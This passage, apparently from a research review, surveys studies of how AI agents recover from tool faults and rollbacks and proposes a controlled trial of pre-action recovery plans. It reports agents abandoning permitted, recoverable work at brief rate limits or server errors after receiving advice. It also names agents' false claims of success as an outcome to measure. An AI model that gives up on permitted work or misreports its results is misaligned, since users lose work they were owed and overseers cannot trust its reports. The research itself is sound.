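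| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.7% | 21.1% | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.7% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

With simple retries, Gemini 3.8 Flash produced duplicate writes in 66% of *UndoBench* runs. The results probably depend more on the retry software and the services than on the models, since it would be surprising if two small Llama models were really better at recovery than Gemini. In Li's experiments, where agents chose their own response to a lost reply, the strongest models rarely duplicated the write.

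The keys helped so little because only three of the 12 workflows used a service that recognised them. When the researchers added support for the keys to all 12, recovery by Gemini and GLM rose to 97%.

The timing of the fault mattered even more. The researchers tested Gemini and GLM on four workflows in which a change has several parts and can stop halfway:

| Recovery method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change |
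|---|---|---|---|
| Simple retries | 77% | 0% | 43% |
| Keys | 77% | 0% | 46% |
| Check the service, then retry | 77% | 26% | 75% |

An agent can safely repeat a call that failed before changing anything, but repeating one that failed partway through can conflict with the changes already made. The checking method recovered a cloud deployment every time but never recovered the other three workflows, one of which was a database migration that had created only some of its tables. In the Git workflow, a leftover lock file blocked every further attempt. An agent that finds a half-finished change still needs a permitted way to repair it, which is a good reason for the shop's recovery plan to list safe stopping points.

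An agent passes *UndoBench* if it completes the task with no missing or duplicate effects. Despite its name, the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents can return a system to its prior state. It has a category for faults during a rollback, but the researchers didn't test that category.

### Restoring an earlier state

Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, did test whether agents can go back. They studied computer-use agents, which look at a screen and work with a mouse and keyboard, on Linux and Windows. The test has four steps:

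1. Record an agent completing a task, and keep the recording only if replaying the same actions succeeds three times.
2. Replay it to a chosen point, then have an agent deliberately do something wrong.
3. Give the agent up to ten steps to recover.
4. Check that the screen matches the chosen point, then replay the rest of the recording and see whether the task still succeeds.

The last step can expose hidden damage, such as a changed settings file that doesn't show on the screen.

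The agents rarely restored an earlier state when nobody told them to. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the study, did so less than 1% of the time on average. Bang and colleagues say that even the strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the computer-use version of GPT-5.4, have limited recovery ability. An agent that corrected its mistake and carried on would usually fail this test, so these results don't show that the agents couldn't finish their tasks.

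Explicitly telling agents to restore the earlier state, and showing them a picture of it, raised their success rate by an average of 17.86 percentage points. This result is more relevant to recovery plans, since a rollback trigger would also be an instruction to go back. General-purpose models gained the most, but none succeeded every time.

An imperfect rollback can make the next step worse. In one case, an agent had to select some text and then align it to the right. The attempted recovery left the mouse pointer over the alignment button, so the agent clicked it without selecting the text. Across whole tasks, adding a recovery step changed Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate from 70.3% to 71.8% and EvoCUA's from 54.9% to 51.6%. With only two runs of each, these differences could be due to chance.

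Given only a few attempts at tasks it had previously failed, EvoCUA solved more of them when software replayed its actions to restore a point partway through than when it started from the beginning. The shop should therefore let software restore its snapshot and leave the agent to decide what to do next.

Few researchers have measured how well AI agents recover. *Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey of 435 works, found 27 that offered any rollback, compared with 269 on retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery worked after stored data had been corrupted, or what it cost. The count of 27 also combines three different operations: correcting an agent's memory, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment. The survey isn't a complete count, but it deliberately searched for work on rollback, so the shortage is probably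 real. *UndoBench* and *Lost in Recovery* appeared after the survey.

### Advice that made agents give up

*AgentFaultBench* (Gupta, 2026) came close to testing written recovery guidance. Agents worked in a private copy of GitLab, where they had to read some files, create one issue, write a report and verify the result. Gupta introduced faults such as a burst of server errors or a short rate limit that refused requests for one or five seconds.

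If an agent tried to finish with something still undone, it received one of two messages. The neutral message offered another turn. The advice listed the unfinished steps and explained how to proceed. Gupta planned 216 matched pairs of runs for each model:

| Model | Success with neutral message | Success with advice | Change in matched pairs, in points | Possible change if all outcomes were known |
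|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 142 of 216 | 124 of 216 | −8.33 | −8.33 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 104 of 212 | 101 of 210 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67 of 200 | 73 of 198 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

The last column matters because some runs crashed or had unclear results. For GPT-4.1, Gupta knew both outcomes in 188 pairs. The run with advice did better in three of these and worse in one, which gives (3 − 1) / 188 = 1.06%. Depending on the outcomes of the other 28 pairs, the runs with advice could have ended up anywhere from ten pairs behind to 24 ahead, so the study can't show whether advice helped GPT-4.1. GPT-4o mini had no missing outcomes, but its tasks all came from three related scenarios, so the loss might be larger or smaller on other work.

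GPT-4o mini succeeded with the neutral message but failed with advice in 20 cases, all of which involved a rate limit. Each time, it read the advice and then stopped without using its tools, which were still available. The advice ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete", and the agent may have treated a delay of a few seconds as a permanent obstacle.

That sentence can't be the whole explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, also did 7.91 points worse with the original advice. All its losses came during bursts of server errors, where it succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the neutral message and none with the original advice. When Gupta removed the instruction to stop and named the tool to use next, Sol still failed all 36 runs.

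Gupta later tested a revised policy with GPT-4o mini on six related tasks. With the new advice, 161 of 192 runs ended in the correct state, compared with 142 of 192 with a neutral message. The outcome of one run with the new advice was unknown, so the gain was 9.90 percentage points if that run failed and 10.42 if it succeeded.

The two studies differed in ways that probably explain the opposite results. In the later one, software automatically retried after rate limits and server errors, so the agent never had to decide whether to give up when they occurred. The new advice also included facts from the software's log, such as whether a request had gone through. It helped most when a request had never reached GitLab, raising success from 9 to 20 of 24 runs. The later study also scored agents on reaching the correct final state instead of following the full procedure, but this doesn't explain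 the reversal, because the original advice had reduced correct final states too.

Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 completed every recoverable task with a known outcome under the revised policy, even without advice, so these tasks were too easy to show whether advice can help a strong model.

A plan written before an action can't include facts that emerge only after a fault, but it can specify where to find them, for example in the log of requests and their idempotency keys. It should also distinguish temporary refusals from permanent ones, so that the agent doesn't abandon a migration halfway because of a five-second rate limit.

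A general warning given in advance helped agents in another test. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, gave agents 400 simulated tasks and made tools fail, either with an error message or by returning wrong information. A prompt that warned of such failures and outlined ways to recover raised the combined scores of all nine models, by up to 20.8 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6's average success with faulty tools rose from 22% to 42%, still far below its 77% when the tools worked. The warning came before the work, as a recovery plan would, but the researchers, not the agents, wrote it. "Recovery" in this test meant retrying, finding another tool or stopping sensibly, and the agents didn't have to undo anything.

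### What the tests cover

No published experiment appears to compare the same agents with and without a required recovery plan. STRATUS's tests isolated the effect of undo, POLAR's tested a search for a way back, and GuardedAct's tested a simulated trial of each repair. The other experiments measured these abilities:

| Study | Main ability measured | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Noticing a fault | Two versions each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 |
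| *UndoBench* | Finishing after a fault | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.2 |
| Bang and colleagues | Restoring an earlier state | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, EvoCUA-32B and two smaller open models |
| Gupta | Finishing after advice | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and others |
| Zhu and colleagues | Finding another way to finish | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and six open models |

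None of these studies includes the leading models of December 2026. Newer models may well do better, but their recovery may not improve as much as their performance on ordinary tasks. Among the six open models that Zhu and colleagues tested, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 18 points on tasks without faults but only 5 points on recovery.

### The missing trial

A fair trial would give every agent the same model, tools, permissions and backup service, then assign each run at random to one of five groups:

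| Group | What happens before a consequential action |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | The agent acts as usual |
| Neutral reminder | The agent gets one more turn to reconsider |
| Unchecked plan | The agent writes the four fields, but nobody checks them |
| Automatic snapshot | Software saves the prior state and asks for no plan |
| Checked plan | The gate saves the prior state and blocks the action until all four fields pass its checks |

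The neutral reminder shows how much an extra turn helps by itself. Comparing the checked plan with the automatic snapshot shows whether the plan adds any benefit beyond having a copy of the data. Agents in groups without a plan shouldn't see any mention of one. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) follows this rule in its test of a rollback tool by removing both the tool and its instructions from the comparison agents' prompts.

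The tasks should include database migrations, access changes, bulk deletions and messages to customers. Some should contain traps from real incidents, such as a backup that disappears along with the data. Simulated customers should keep placing orders, so that a careless rollback erases the newer ones. Perhaps a third of the tasks should have no fault, to measure how often requiring a plan blocks useful work. Jarmak recommends that researchers state the fault, the data to protect and the measure of acceptable recovery before each test, which would stop them from choosing a favourable measure afterwards.

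The trial should report at least these outcomes:

| Outcome | Measurement |
|---|---|
| Permanent harm | Data lost for good, including later writes, and harmful effects that nobody can undo |
| Recovery time | Time from the last correct order before the fault to the next correct one |
| Useful work | Tasks completed correctly, with refused tasks counted as incomplete |
| Plan quality | Whether each field works when separate software follows the plan |
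| False reports | Claims of success or recovery that the system's records contradict |
| Cost | Extra time, computing expense and requests to people |

Measuring plan quality would test the fourth ability directly. In the shop's migration, for example, the software would load the named snapshot, plant a fault to see whether the failure rate rises and the trigger fires, and check that the engineer can log in. A plan could pass the snapshot test and fail the fault test, and a single score would not show which one it failed.

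If permanent data loss occurred in 10% of runs without a plan and 5% of runs with one, a test would need about 430 independent runs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Repeating a few tasks hundreds of times wouldn't be enough, because runs of the same task aren't independent. *UndoBench*'s main experiment had 5,760 runs but only 12 workflows, so its estimate that keys improved recovery by 10.7 points has an uncertainty range of 0 to 24 points.

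The researchers should also publish each group's success rate, not just which group did best. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods can fail almost every time without the rankings showing it. Suppose one recovery method works 90% of the time and another 80%. If each gets one try, the chance that only the better one works is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. If the methods work 20% and 10% of the time, the chance is 0.2 × 0.9, which is also 18%. The chance that only the worse one works is 8% in both cases, so a record of which method won would look the same for both pairs.

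Xu and colleagues found the same problem in tests of three GPT-5.6 models on 12 failed tasks. For the model called Luna, repeated comparisons with one try per method gave the same best method or methods 85% of the time, but those methods succeeded in only 1.4% of new attempts. The comparisons matched because every method usually failed, which left them all tied for first place. Across the three models, more than half of all attempts didn't follow the test's required procedure. Researchers should keep attempts like these in the trial's results and report how much any unknown outcomes could change the answer.

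A separate experiment should test how recovery plans affect the people who approve actions. Engineers would review the same proposed actions with or without a recovery plan, and some of the plans would name a snapshot that doesn't load. If engineers approved more harmful actions when they saw a plan, the requirement could increase damage in companies that rely on human approval, even if it made agents safer when they worked alone.
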